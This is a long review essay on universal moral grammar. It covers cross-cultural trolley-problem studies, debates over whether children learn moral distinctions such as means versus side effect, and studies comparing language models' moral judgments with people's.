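By contrast, Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues found that the Yali, small-scale farmers in the highlands of Papua, rarely chose to sacrifice one person to save five. Their 2020 study replaced the runaway trolley with a falling tree. Winking and Koster describe the rate of acceptance as lower than any reported before.

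Psychologists usually take a refusal to sacrifice one person to save others as a sign that someone is following a rule against killing. Michał Białek, one of the researchers, offers another explanation in PsyPost's *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person* (2021). Participants said they feared that the victim's relatives would take revenge on the person who acted, and possibly on his family or the whole village, so their refusal could be "a cold calculation" of costs and benefits.

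Suppose a man expects that turning the tree onto one person will lead to five revenge killings. Acting would then lead to six deaths and doing nothing to five, so he should refuse even if he cares only about the number of deaths. A second man expects only two revenge killings, so acting would still save lives overall, but he may refuse because the two are likely to be his brothers. A third man may refuse because he thinks it wrong to kill an innocent person, whatever happens next. Researchers who surveyed them would count all three as agreeing. Gawronski and Ng have shown that a refusal can also come from a simple preference for doing nothing.

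Researchers could separate these reasons by changing the story. If nobody would learn who had turned the tree, or if the victim had no living relatives, people who fear revenge should become more willing to act, while people who follow a rule against killing should still refuse. Researchers could also ask separately what a person would do and what would be right. In Nicaragua, one elderly participant said that a victim's family would try to kill the killer, but added that the man in the story had still saved the five.

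If the reports of fear are accurate, a moral grammarian could reasonably discount the Yali refusals as prudence rather than moral judgment. The same standard would have to apply elsewhere, including to an American who refuses to push the man because he is afraid of going to prison.

Even if fear of revenge explains the Yali answers, the difference between acting and not acting still matters. The explanation works only if the one person's relatives would blame the man for turning the tree, while the five people's relatives would not blame him for leaving it alone. In that case the distinction is part of the local rules of revenge, and people have to take it into account whether or not they think it matters morally.

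Many more people accepted the sacrifice in Nicaragua than in Papua. Białek says that the Nicaraguan villagers showed "a totally reversed pattern of responses", but neither result suggests that anyone would rather push a man to his death than divert a danger towards him.

### Intention in ten societies

The rules in Mikhail's model prohibit intentional battery and homicide, so the model can describe people's judgments only if those people care what the agent intended. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people do this, with 322 participants in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and the rural community of Storozhnitsa.

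Each participant heard four stories about four kinds of wrong: hitting a man, stealing a bag, poisoning a well and breaking a food taboo. In some stories the agent acted on purpose or had a motive for the act, and in others he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants judged how bad the act was, whether the agent should be punished and what others would think of him.

On average, the odds of a judgment one step harsher were five times as high when the act was intentional. They were 20 times as high for theft, seven times for poisoning and only 1.5 times for the food taboo. The effect was largest in the two Western societies and was not significant overall among the Himba or on Yasawa. The Hadza, too, gave intention little or no weight in some of the serious cases. It is simpler to judge whether harm was deliberate or accidental than whether deliberate harm was a means or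 a side effect, so people who ignore the first distinction when judging a poisoned well can hardly be applying a rule that depends on the second.

Societies agreed more about some excuses. In another set of stories, a man hit someone who was attacking him, or someone who was standing between him and a bucket he needed to put out a fire. People in nearly every society, including Yasawans, judged these acts far more leniently than an ordinary blow. But insanity and honest mistakes were strong excuses in Los Angeles and not on Yasawa. Mikhail's 2013 definition of battery allows such excuses under "privilege", although he would have to explain why some count only in certain societies.

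Barrett and colleagues concluded that intentions and other reasons for action play some part in moral judgment everywhere, but that their role varies between societies. The anthropologist Dan Sperber finds such variation plausible, but argues in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* that the study gives the conclusion little support. He points out that Yasawans gave nearly the same mild rating to every act in the first set of stories, perhaps because they thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might explain some or all of the variation. But Yasawans did distinguish between acts in the stories about excuses, so they were not always choosing the middle.

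*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) argues against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intention. The effect of intention varied about as much from one kind of wrong to another as it did between societies. Americans also ignore intention in some cases, such as speeding. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) reports that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring disaster even if the couple did not know they were related. Yet the same people distinguish between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and on purpose.

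### Is omission bias a parameter?

The absence of omission bias in Mexico and Nicaragua undermines the idea that every distinction found among web volunteers belongs to a shared human endowment. It does not directly contradict Mikhail's formal model, because the model produces verdicts rather than degrees of badness, and its rescue principle already forbids some failures to act.

Hauser responded by comparing the distinction between acting and not acting to a parameter in language. On this view, experience can switch that distinction on or off, while the means/side-effect distinction is a universal principle. He added that the comparison makes sense "only if there is variation but it is constrained". He also admitted that the principles proposed so far explained neither what moral systems share nor how they differ.

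For omission bias, the constraint could be that no society regularly judges letting someone die to be worse than killing them for the same purpose. The differences in that direction in Nicaragua are too small to count against this, but a large and repeated difference would.

A parameter should also apply across topics, as English speakers put the verb before the object whatever they are talking about. If a community has switched omission bias off, its members should treat acts and omissions alike in stories about theft, injury and broken promises as well as in trolley cases. The results for intention are discouraging for the hypothesis, because the importance of intention depends so much on the kind of wrong. Proposing separate parameters for intention in theft, poisoning and food taboos would only restate the data.

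Finally, defenders need to explain what sets the parameter and when. Hauser called for research on which experiences matter, at what age they affect children and how easily the result can change. He suggested studying children adopted into another culture. If moral parameters work like those of a first language, a child who moves from a Maya village to a city at three should grow up to judge as people in the city do, while someone who moves at thirty may still judge as the villagers do.

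Haidt and Baron's finding about friends suggests a simpler explanation that needs no parameter. People everywhere may follow the same rule, that failing to help is as bad as doing harm when the people involved have strong obligations to each other. The villagers would then differ from web volunteers only in whom they imagine when they hear the story. Researchers could test this by telling Maya villagers that everyone in the story is a stranger from a distant city, and telling city dwellers that they are all cousins. If omission bias appeared among the villagers and disappeared among the city dwellers, the two groups would share a rule, though both could have learned it.

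## Can children learn these distinctions from experience?

People in one village, or in 42 countries, could share a moral rule because each learned it as a child. Moral grammarians doubt that children could learn rules as subtle as the principle of double effect from their experience. This is called the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail describes it as one of the theory's two fundamental arguments, alongside the argument for moral grammar.

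### The argument and its critics

Mikhail and Susan Dwyer put the argument in different words, but its steps are roughly these:

1. Even young children judge by complex distinctions, such as the one between harm as a means and harm as a side effect.
2. To learn such a distinction from experience, a child would need evidence that favours it over simpler rules.
3. Children's experience contains too little of this evidence.
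4. So children do not learn the distinction from experience alone.
5. Whatever children know without learning it from experience is innate.
6. So the distinction, or the knowledge that produces it, is innate.

Dwyer defended premise 3 in 1999 by arguing that nobody had explained in detail how a child gets from the many orders and reprimands parents give to moral rules. Her description of what children hear seems accurate. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite an analysis of family conversations in which parents rarely taught young children moral rules explicitly and mostly said "no!" or "don't!" when they did.

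Mikhail reads the philosopher Chandra Sripada as arguing against premise 1. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, Mikhail replies that Sripada seems to think children learn simple commands such as "share your toys", when even young children's moral knowledge resembles a legal code with theories of crime and contract. Mikhail argues that explicit instruction, imitation, socialization and similar processes cannot explain this knowledge, so it "may be innate". Because he is reasoning by elimination, a learning process missing from his list could defeat the argument.

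Most other critics deny premise 3. In *Is Morality Innate* (2007), Prinz replies to Dwyer that parents react differently when a child hurts someone than when she breaks a mere convention, so children do receive evidence about which rules are moral. Kim Sterelny (2010) accepts that moral thinking develops reliably and is probably an adaptation, but argues that adults organize children's surroundings in ways that help them learn it.

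Shaun Nichols grants that moral rules are subtle and that parents seldom spell them out, but he thinks children can work out the subtleties from a few reprimands because they are good at statistics without knowing it. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, summarizes Nichols as denying that children's evidence is poor. Whether the evidence is poor therefore depends on what a child can infer from it.

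### What preschoolers judge

To follow Mikhail's rules, children must consider what an agent intended. Older theories in the tradition of Piaget and Kohlberg held that children judge only by outcomes until some time between 6 and 10. Against this view, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) cite several experiments in which 3-year-olds took intention into account once researchers had removed confusing features from the stories. But Proft and Rakoczy (2018) list some studies that found judgments based on intention at age 3 and others that found none even at 5 or 6. They attribute part of the confusion to researchers using the term "intent-based" too broadly.

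The results also depend on what researchers ask. Martin et al. (2022) studied how children aged 4 to 9 punish people and choose partners. Younger children punished mainly according to the outcome, but children considered intention at an earlier age when choosing a partner. So a child who wants to punish someone for an accident may still understand that it was accidental.

Preschoolers have also judged simplified trolley cases. *The contact principle and utilitarian moral judgments in young children* (Pellizzoni, Siegal and Surian, 2010) reports three experiments with 207 preschoolers and 28 adults. The large majority of children aged 3 to 5 favoured hurting one person to save five, but not hurting five to save one. Most of them accepted the sacrifice only if the agent did not have to touch the victim. This fairly subtle pattern appears early, but objecting to contact is different from applying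 the principle of double effect, and "don't push" is among the first rules many parents teach.

In 2019, Niklas Dworazik and colleagues gave five dilemmas to 56 German children aged 3 to 6 and to their mothers. Jean-Tron, Garduño-Espinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Early ethics*, repeated the study with 75 mothers and children at a hospital in Mexico City and used it to assess universal moral grammar. In their stories, a ball rolls towards a group of children and could at worst injure someone. The table shows the share in each group who chose to act.

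| What the character can do | German mothers | German children | Mexican mothers | Mexican children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the ball from five children onto one (like Switch) | 79% | 77% | 83% | 65% |
| Drop a child through a hatch to stop the ball | 36% | 57% | 60% | 55% |
| Push a child off a bridge to stop the ball (like Footbridge) | 18% | 55% | 23% | 45% |
| Push a child out of the ball's way, hurting the child slightly | 82% | 75% | 37% | 55% |
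| Divert the ball from a set of toys onto a child | 9% | 37% | 5% | 39% |

Jean-Tron and colleagues tested for double effect by comparing the diversion with the hatch, and for an objection to contact by comparing the hatch with the push. Mothers in both countries drew both distinctions. German children drew only the first, and Mexican children's judgments of the cases differed so little that the differences could have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that Mexican preschoolers had not yet acquired either principle, and suggested culture, income and illness as possible reasons why they differed from the German children.

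The percentages make that contrast look doubtful, and they are a better guide than the paper's test statistics, which do not match its p-values. Between the diversion and the push, acceptance fell by 22 points among German children and 20 among Mexican children. If one treats each child's answers as unrelated, a gap as large as the Mexican one would arise by chance only about once in 80 samples. The researchers tested only the two halves of this gap, each about 10 points, and 75 children are too few to measure a difference that small well. By the same rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the Mexican children's gap between the diversion and the hatch runs from about −5 to 26 points, which includes the German gap of 20.

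All four groups ranked these three cases in the same order. Mothers and children differed in the size of the drop from the diversion to the push, which was about 60 points for mothers in both countries. But these studies cannot show that the children were following double effect. Dropping a child through a hatch both uses her as a means and exposes her to a new threat, and neither study included a version of Loop. The preschool studies also disagree on which distinction comes first, since Pellizzoni's children objected to contact and the German children hardly distinguished the push from the hatch.

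Some of the children may not have followed the stories. In a control case where diverting the ball would save one child but hit five, the Mexican children showed no clear preference. The Moral Sense Test excluded volunteers who failed such controls. More than a third of the children in both countries would also have let the ball hit a child to save some toys, although older Mexican children were less inclined to.

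Under Mikhail's model, pushing a child out of danger is not battery if the child would presumably agree to it, so the act should be permissible. Yet 63% of the Mexican mothers chose not to push, compared with 18% of the German mothers. Most of the Mexican children had a chronic disease, which may have made their mothers unusually wary of causing any injury. If the difference instead reflects culture, the rule about hypothetical consent is less universal than the model implies.

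Children also tended to answer like their own mothers. In Germany, mothers and children gave the same answer 71% of the time, compared with 58% expected from random pairing. In Mexico, they agreed 56% of the time, compared with 48% expected, though no single dilemma showed significant agreement. Either upbringing or shared genes could explain this similarity, and only a study of adopted children could separate the two.

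The age at which children draw a distinction also doesn't settle whether they learned it from experience. A distinction that grows sharper between preschool and adulthood may come from experience, or it may mature late, as adult teeth do. Even a distinction already present at age 3 might come from three years of being scolded.

### How a few examples can teach a narrow rule

Nichols's explanation borrows from research on how children learn words. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) describes an experiment in which 3- and 4-year-olds heard a new word for a Dalmatian. After one example, they applied the word to dogs in general, but after hearing it for three Dalmatians, they applied it only to Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians.

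Cognitive scientists call this the size principle. Among rules that fit all the examples, the one that covers the fewest cases gains the most support. May illustrates it with a friend who secretly picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it 12 times, never getting more than 5. Any of the dice could produce these rolls. But each particular roll has a probability of 1/6 on the six-sided die and 1/10 on the ten-sided one, so the whole series is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

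For rules, the formula is:

probability of the examples if the rule is true = (1 ÷ number of cases the rule covers)ⁿ

Here n is the number of examples. Suppose a girl is trying to work out her parents' rule about dishes. The narrow rule, "do not break dishes", covers 4 kinds of case: dropping them, throwing them, knocking them over and stepping on them. The broad rule, "do not let dishes get broken", covers those 4 plus 8 more in which she merely fails to prevent a breakage, such as watching the dog tug at the tablecloth.

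Her parents scold her three times, each time for breaking something herself. This fits both the narrow rule, "do not do this", and the broad one, "do not let this happen". But if the scoldings are a random selection from the cases that the true rule covers, their probability is (1/4)³, or 1/64, under the narrow rule and (1/12)³, or 1/1,728, under the broad one. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 27 to 1. If she started with no preference, she should now be about 96% sure of it. She has learned the narrow rule although nobody told her that letting it happen was all right.

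Her initial beliefs matter too. If she had started out thinking the broad rule was nine times as likely as the narrow one, the same three scoldings would leave the narrow rule ahead by only 3 to 1. A single scolding for ignoring the dog would eliminate the narrow rule, because it does not cover that case.

Nichols explains the means/side-effect distinction in a similar way. The outcomes people cause intentionally are a subset of those they foresee. In May's example, a child might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off a fire alarm knowing the noise will make her cry. A learner who hears adults condemn only the first kind of act should infer a rule against causing distress on purpose.

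Children may not hear only about wrongs done by intentional action. May points out that people often wrong each other through omissions and foreseeable side effects, such as unpaid debts and unwashed dishes, and parents do scold children for carelessness. Under the size principle, those scoldings should teach children a broad rule, so Nichols's account works only if children assign them to separate rules about taking care.

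The assumption of random selection is also doubtful. Parents may scold a child for breaking a plate because they heard the crash, but when the dog breaks one, they may never notice that she watched and did nothing. If parents rarely notice omissions, the three scoldings would be about equally likely under either rule, and the 27 to 1 advantage would disappear. A child who understood this would draw no conclusion about omissions.

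Lopez suggests that children also get evidence from adults, who may scold a child more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for refusing to share his own. This would teach him directly that taking is worse, which is closer to omission bias. It differs from learning through the size principle, since the child hears that both acts are wrong.

### Experiments on learning new rules

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) proposed the size principle as an alternative to both innate moral grammar and emotion-based theories. They taught participants unfamiliar rules by showing them violations. After one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome, participants inferred that the rule prohibited causing the outcome but did not prohibit allowing it. In *Rational rules*, Nichols calls such rules act-based.

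The learning account does not easily explain why participants would settle on an act-based rule at once. One example supports the narrow rule only weakly, by 3 to 1 in the illustration above, so participants who did this probably already expected an act-based rule. A nativist would say that this expectation is innate.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, argue that people could have learned this bias from experience. Someone who encounters mostly act-based rules may come to expect new rules to be act-based too. Psychologists call this kind of general belief about rules an overhypothesis. In the first of three studies, participants learned either three act-based rules or three broader rules that also prohibited allowing an outcome. Those who learned the broader rules were more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome.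 In the second study, learning three broader rules had more effect than learning one. In the third, reading about laws that punish people even for accidents made participants more likely to interpret a new rule that way.

A few examples can shift the expectation, which would not happen if it were a fixed innate rule. But an innate expectation can still change with evidence. The participants already knew many rules before the experiments, so the results cannot show what they would have expected without any experience.

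Partington, Nichols and Kushnir tested the size principle more directly, using norms that apply only to some people. (The Mbuti of central Africa, for example, thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers.) The researchers showed 480 adults an imaginary island with two groups of creatures, Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. A video then labelled four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. Participants judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

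If the ban on ribbons applied to everyone, it would be a striking coincidence for all four offenders to come from a small minority, so participants should infer that the rule binds only that minority. If the offenders come from a large majority, the coincidence is slight. The table compares the adults' answers with the formula's predictions for a learner who starts with no preference. The last column, calculated for this report, uses the same formula but counts the four violations as one.

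| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Formula's prediction | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Formula with one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% | 17% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 33% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 44% |

The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction, but they applied the rule to the other group much more often than the formula predicts. Partington and colleagues explain this as a bias towards inclusive rules, but a bias alone does not fit the numbers well. If the share of people giving an answer reflects how strongly a typical person believes it, participants must have initially favoured the inclusive rule by about 240 to 1 to produce the result for the 20% group, but only by about 2 to 1 for the 80% group. Counting the four violations as a single example fits much better. Perhaps participants saw the video as one demonstration of the rule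 rather than four independent pieces of evidence.

If people generally discount repeated examples in this way, the girl's three scoldings about dishes would favour the narrow rule by closer to 3 to 1 than 27 to 1. She could still learn the rule, but she would need more varied evidence or an overhypothesis to start from.

The second study tested 120 children aged 5 to 8 over video calls. When the offenders came from the 20% minority, 38% of the answers from 7- and 8-year-olds extended the rule to the other group, similar to the adults. Among 5- and 6-year-olds, the figure was 66%, and their judgments were about equally inclusive whichever group the offenders came from. The younger children showed some sensitivity to the size of the group only when they stated the rule in their own words.

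Pellizzoni's children were already making distinctions at ages 3 to 5, which is awkward for the learning account. Children this young can reason in the way that account proposes about other things, as the Dalmatian experiment shows. In another experiment that Partington and colleagues describe, 3- and 4-year-olds saw someone take blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles, and inferred that the person liked blue flowers. But an experiment on who has to obey a rule about ribbons does not show that preschoolers learn the difference between doing and allowing, or between means and side effects, in the same way.

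### What the learner has to start with

Statistical learning selects from a list of candidate rules but does not explain where the list comes from. To compare her two rules about dishes, the girl must already distinguish breaking a plate from letting one break, which requires concepts of action and cause. A rule about means and side effects requires the concept of intention as well. She must also understand that the scolding means she has done something wrong, and not just that her father is in a bad mood.

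The size principle makes the choice of candidate rules matter even more. If all three scoldings happened on a Tuesday, "do not break dishes on Tuesdays" would fit the evidence and cover fewer cases than either of her rules. Partington and colleagues acknowledge that a learner who gave every logically possible rule an equal chance would end up with one that covered only the examples she had seen, and would learn nothing about new cases. Some rules must therefore be more plausible than others from the start, and a nativist can argue that a moral grammar makes them so.

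Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2017) try to specify what a learner starts with. Their learner has an abstract scheme for giving weight to other people's interests, and works out from scattered examples how much weight those around her give to different people. She has to learn how much a stranger matters compared with a brother, but not that other people's interests can matter at all.

Such assumptions concede the argument only if they are specific to morality. Children need concepts of cause and intention to understand any human action, and the research on reading and on non-moral judgment suggests that adults use these concepts well outside morality. An innate concept of intention would therefore be compatible with Nichols's view, but an innate concept of wrongness or an innate list of excuses would count against it.

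There is some evidence that people have a special ability to reason about rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which Leda Cosmides and John Tooby used a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. Participants had to check whether anything violated a rule, and they did much better when the rule set a minimum age for drinking alcohol than when it linked numbers and colours. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that this ability had evolved for social rules. Practice could also explain the result, since everybody has spent years watching for people who break rules. And an ability to spot violations would help a child learn any set of rules, whether or not those rules included double effect.

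A better nativist answer is that Nichols has explained only the easy part of double effect. A child could use the size principle to learn that a rule covers intended harm but not harm as a side effect. But double effect also requires that the good outweigh the harm and that there be no better alternative. A child who had learned only the narrow rule would see nothing wrong with diverting a ball from one child onto five, since the five injuries would be side effects. She would need further rules for weighing harms, comparing alternatives and recognizing excuses such as self-defence, and the experiments so far have not shown anyone learning these from examples.

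Nichols does extend his account to another of Mikhail's rules, the principle of natural liberty, which holds that whatever is not forbidden is permissible. As May explains it, children could infer this principle from the way people teach. If a teacher who knows all the rules lists only what is forbidden, a sensible pupil concludes that the rest is allowed. This shows only that children could learn the principle this way. Since nativists usually claim only that learning is an unlikely explanation, showing that it is possible weakens their argument without refuting it.

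Research on what parents say to their children would be a stricter test of the account. If Nichols is right, the Maya villagers who showed no omission bias should scold children for letting harm happen nearly as readily as for causing it, and Maya parents in the city should do so less. The same pattern would appear if experience switched a moral parameter on or off. But a parameter has only a few settings, whereas a statistical learner should pick up whatever rule fits the evidence, including one under which letting harm happen is worse than causing it. Researchers could try to teach preschoolers that reversed rule in a game. Failure would be hard to interpret in 8-year-olds, who have had years to form overhypotheses. But if 3-year-olds resisted the reversed rule after many clear examples and learned the usual one from a few, nativism would explain the results better. May adds that AI could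 provide a further test, since systems that failed to learn moral rules under the conditions of childhood would count against Nichols, though today's language models learn under very different conditions.

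## Factor-by-factor tests of moral judgment in language models

Researchers have to find out which moral distinctions a language model draws before asking how it could learn them. The usual method is to change one factor in a dilemma, keep the rest the same, and compare how the model's answers and people's answers change. The factor might be whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the agent acts or lets the harm happen, whether the harm was avoidable, or whether the agent uses personal force.

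In the Moral Sense Test, for example, 56% of volunteers accepted the sacrifice in Ned's story, where the harm is a means, and 72% accepted it in Oscar's, where the harm is a side effect. A model that accepted the first sacrifice 74% of the time and the second 90% of the time would show the same 16-point gap as the volunteers, though it would accept both sacrifices more often. A model that accepted both 64% of the time would match the volunteers' average across the two cases without distinguishing between them.

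Researchers measure a model's moral judgments either by reading off the probability that the model assigns to each answer or by asking the same question many times, with some randomness in the replies. If a model accepts a sacrifice 60% of the time, the result is more like one person who keeps changing her mind than a population in which 60% of people hold that view. Models' answers also vary with the wording of the question and the order of the options, so careful studies average over several versions.

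### Sixty-two stories from psychology papers

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an early study of this kind, *MoCa*. They took 62 moral dilemmas from four earlier papers, collected yes-or-no answers to each from 25 people, and had two experts label the dilemmas by five factors. In one dilemma, a teenager will die whatever happens, his death is necessary to save others, and killing him takes personal force.

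For each factor, the researchers calculated:

effect = average acceptance in stories with the feature − average acceptance in stories without it

They tested models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, including ChatGPT and the first version of Claude. The table gives their main results for four of the factors.

| Factor | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the harm | More accepting of side effects than of means | No model showed a clear preference |
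| Personal force | Less accepting when the agent uses it | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 responded as people did |
| Avoidability | More accepting when the victim would suffer the harm anyway | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude responded much more strongly than the other models |
| Who benefits | More accepting when the agent's own life is at stake | ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more accepting when only others benefited |

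The fifth factor was whether the agent redirects the source of the danger or its potential victims. GPT-4's answers seemed to favor one over the other, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The result for the role of the harm is weak evidence that these models lacked the means/side-effect distinction. Nie and colleagues averaged over different stories instead of changing one detail in otherwise identical ones. If most stories with personal force also used harm as a means, part of one factor's effect would be counted as the other's. Sixty-two stories are also too few to rule out a preference as modest as the one Feltz and May found in people when there was no physical contact.

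The researchers also scored how often each model gave the same answer (yes, no or ambiguous) as people. GPT-4 did best, with 42% agreement. But people were nearly evenly split on 29 of the 62 stories, so a program that called every story ambiguous would have scored 47%.

One of their side experiments shows how misleading such scores can be. They searched for an instruction that would bring text-davinci-002, an early version of GPT-3.5, closer to people, and found "James is a consequentialist", which raised agreement from 32% to 40%. A second measure, limited to the 33 stories on which most people leaned one way, gives the chance that the model rates a story people accept above one they reject. Guessing would score 0.5. With the new instruction, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.46. Both figures are imprecise, but they suggest that the instruction brought the overall level of the model's ratings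 closer to people's while removing any tendency to rate the stories people accept above those they reject.

After seeing a few examples, the same model could label the moral factors in these stories with 71% accuracy. So a model might recognize a factor without giving it any weight in its verdicts. That would be the reverse of what researchers found in people, who use the means/side-effect distinction but often cannot state it. However, the 71% figure covers all five factors, so it is only weak evidence about whether the model recognizes that distinction.

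### Noor renovates a park

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write large numbers of matched stories from a template that specifies what causes what. When harm is a means, the action causes the harm and the harm brings about the benefit. When it is a side effect, the action causes the harm and the benefit separately. In Mikhail's act trees, harm as a means is on the trunk and harm as a side effect is on a branch.

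The template varies three factors with two options each, so every scenario has eight versions. GPT-4 wrote 50 scenarios, or 400 dilemmas in all. One is about Noor, an architect who can renovate a city park:

- **Means, avoidable, acting.** As a means to better facilities, the work deprives residents of a park they love. They would keep it if Noor did not renovate. She renovates.
- **Means, inevitable, acting.** Everything is the same, except that residents would lose the park anyway because the city has ordered construction.
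- **Means, avoidable, not acting.** Noor's colleague is about to renovate the park. Noor could prevent it and does not.

In a first experiment, 80 people checked that the harms and benefits in ten scenarios were about as serious as intended. Another 100 people then each read 16 stories with mild harms and benefits, and rated how permissible the agent's conduct was and whether the agent had intended the harm. The table shows how each factor changed their average ratings.

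| Change in the story | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means, not a side effect | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| Harm is avoidable, not inevitable | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Agent acts instead of letting it happen | +0.08 | +0.03 |

Fränken and colleagues gave the same stories to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Both models rated conduct less permissible, and the harm more intended, when the harm was a means to an end and when it was avoidable. Neither model clearly distinguished acting from not acting.

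The paper also reports no clear difference between people's judgments of acting and of letting harm happen, but its figures suggest a small one. The 95% interval for the effect on permissibility runs from 0.02 to 0.15, so participants found acting slightly more permissible, the reverse of omission bias. The researchers suspect that the extra person in the omission stories changed people's intuitions. To prevent the harm, Noor would have to block a colleague's project, which many people would consider worse than staying out of it.

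Thomson's test of removing the victims reveals a more serious problem with the means stories. If every resident were away during the work, nobody would miss the park and its facilities would improve just the same. Closing the park may be a means, but the residents' disappointment is a side effect of closing it. GPT-4 also had trouble with this distinction. When the researchers asked it to write both kinds of story at once, it did not reliably distinguish them, so they had to generate each kind separately.

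A model could therefore have lowered its ratings in response to the words "as a means to" without working out the structure of the plan. Labeling the harm as a means already supplies part of the act tree. This may also be why GPT-4 drew the distinction in this study but not in the 2023 one, though this study also used milder harms and ratings instead of yes-or-no answers.

Later work suggests that finding the relevant features is the harder step for some models. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two experiments that Daniel Kilov and colleagues published in 2025. GPT-4o scored significantly higher than non-expert people on four of five measures of moral competence when given standard stories. When new stories hid the morally relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at identifying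 those features.

### Forty-one dilemmas, some of them Mikhail's

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) came closer to testing moral grammar itself in *Human Realignment*, a study for lawyers. They asked whether judges could safely take advice from language models, and gave 41 dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. Some of the dilemmas came from Mikhail's experiments, and the paper discusses the principle of double effect by name. The data on human judgments came from Mikhail's research and a website of trolley problems.

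The models accepted more sacrifices than people did, 64% compared with 52%. GPT-4 accepted 79% and o3-mini 76%. Engel and colleagues also compared how much acceptance changed from one dilemma to another. For each one-point change in people's acceptance, the models' acceptance changed by 0.33 points. When human acceptance fell by 30 points, the models' acceptance fell by only about 10.

The paper also gives a simpler score, the gap between the human and model figures for each dilemma. This score cannot separate level from pattern, as three invented models show:

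| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Average gap from people | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 50% | 20% | | |
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 0% | 20 points | 1 |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 60% | 20 points | 0.33 |
| Model C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20 points | 0 |

All three models' judgments are equally far from people's on average. Model A draws exactly the distinctions people draw and differs only in being more reluctant, while Model C draws none.

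The slope of 0.33 has its own weaknesses. GPT-3.5 gave 60% of the answers used to calculate it, so the slope is less informative about the newer models. GPT-3.5 also often declined to choose, which the researchers counted as leaving the trolley alone. Errors in the human figures would lower the slope. The 20,498 answers came from only three models and 41 stories, so the differences are less certain than the paper's significance tests imply.

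The models' answers to Switch and Footbridge look more like people's. Together, the models chose to turn the trolley 76% of the time and to push the man 21% of the time. But GPT-3.5 declined to choose in 75% of its answers to Footbridge, and GPT-4 in about half. Declining to choose is different from judging the push to be wrong. The paper's text describes GPT-4's other answers as mostly decisions not to push, but the overall figure of 21% is possible only if most of them were decisions to push.

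Engel and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of the distinction that double effect draws. The comparison does not support this, because personal force could explain the difference just as well. In another case, a surgeon can save five patients by cutting up a healthy one for organs, which Mikhail's rules forbid as battery used as a means. GPT-4 chose to do it every time, whereas o3-mini refused in 72% of its answers and GPT-3.5 in 93%. GPT-4's answers seem to count against double effect, but it may have been answering a question about a lever, because the researchers had fitted cases without a trolley into the same format by adding a last line, for example that pulling a lever would save five patients.

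The researchers then instructed the models to respect human dignity by treating nobody as a mere means and not weighing lives against each other. Across all the dilemmas, GPT-4 still accepted 70% of the sacrifices, while o3-mini accepted 13%. In Switch, GPT-4 always turned the trolley and o3-mini never did. In Footbridge, neither ever pushed. GPT-4's answers to this pair match what double effect requires, but o3-mini followed the instruction more faithfully, since turning the trolley weighs five lives against one.

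The journal version of the study, published in *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 2026, adds four models from other companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to human judgments. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo strongly favoured saving the greater number and responded little to instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most. Not all language models, therefore, share GPT-4's strong preference for sacrifice. Claude's ranking alone does not show that it judges by human principles, because a model can come closest to people by matching their average judgment, the distinctions they make, or a mixture of the two.

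### Hostages, screams and families

Another study measured the two kinds of agreement separately from the start. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, began with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". In one of them, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers wrote up to three variations of each dilemma:

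- **Consequences.** Killing the leader could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- **Emotion.** The hostages scream in terror and plead for help on a recording.
- **Relationship.** The hostages are your own family.

They gave these to 22 fine-tuned models from six developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek-V3. On the original stories, 19 of the 22 usually kept to the rule. Nearly all became more likely to break it in the variations, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that seldom broke rules in the original stories shifted about as much as models that often did.

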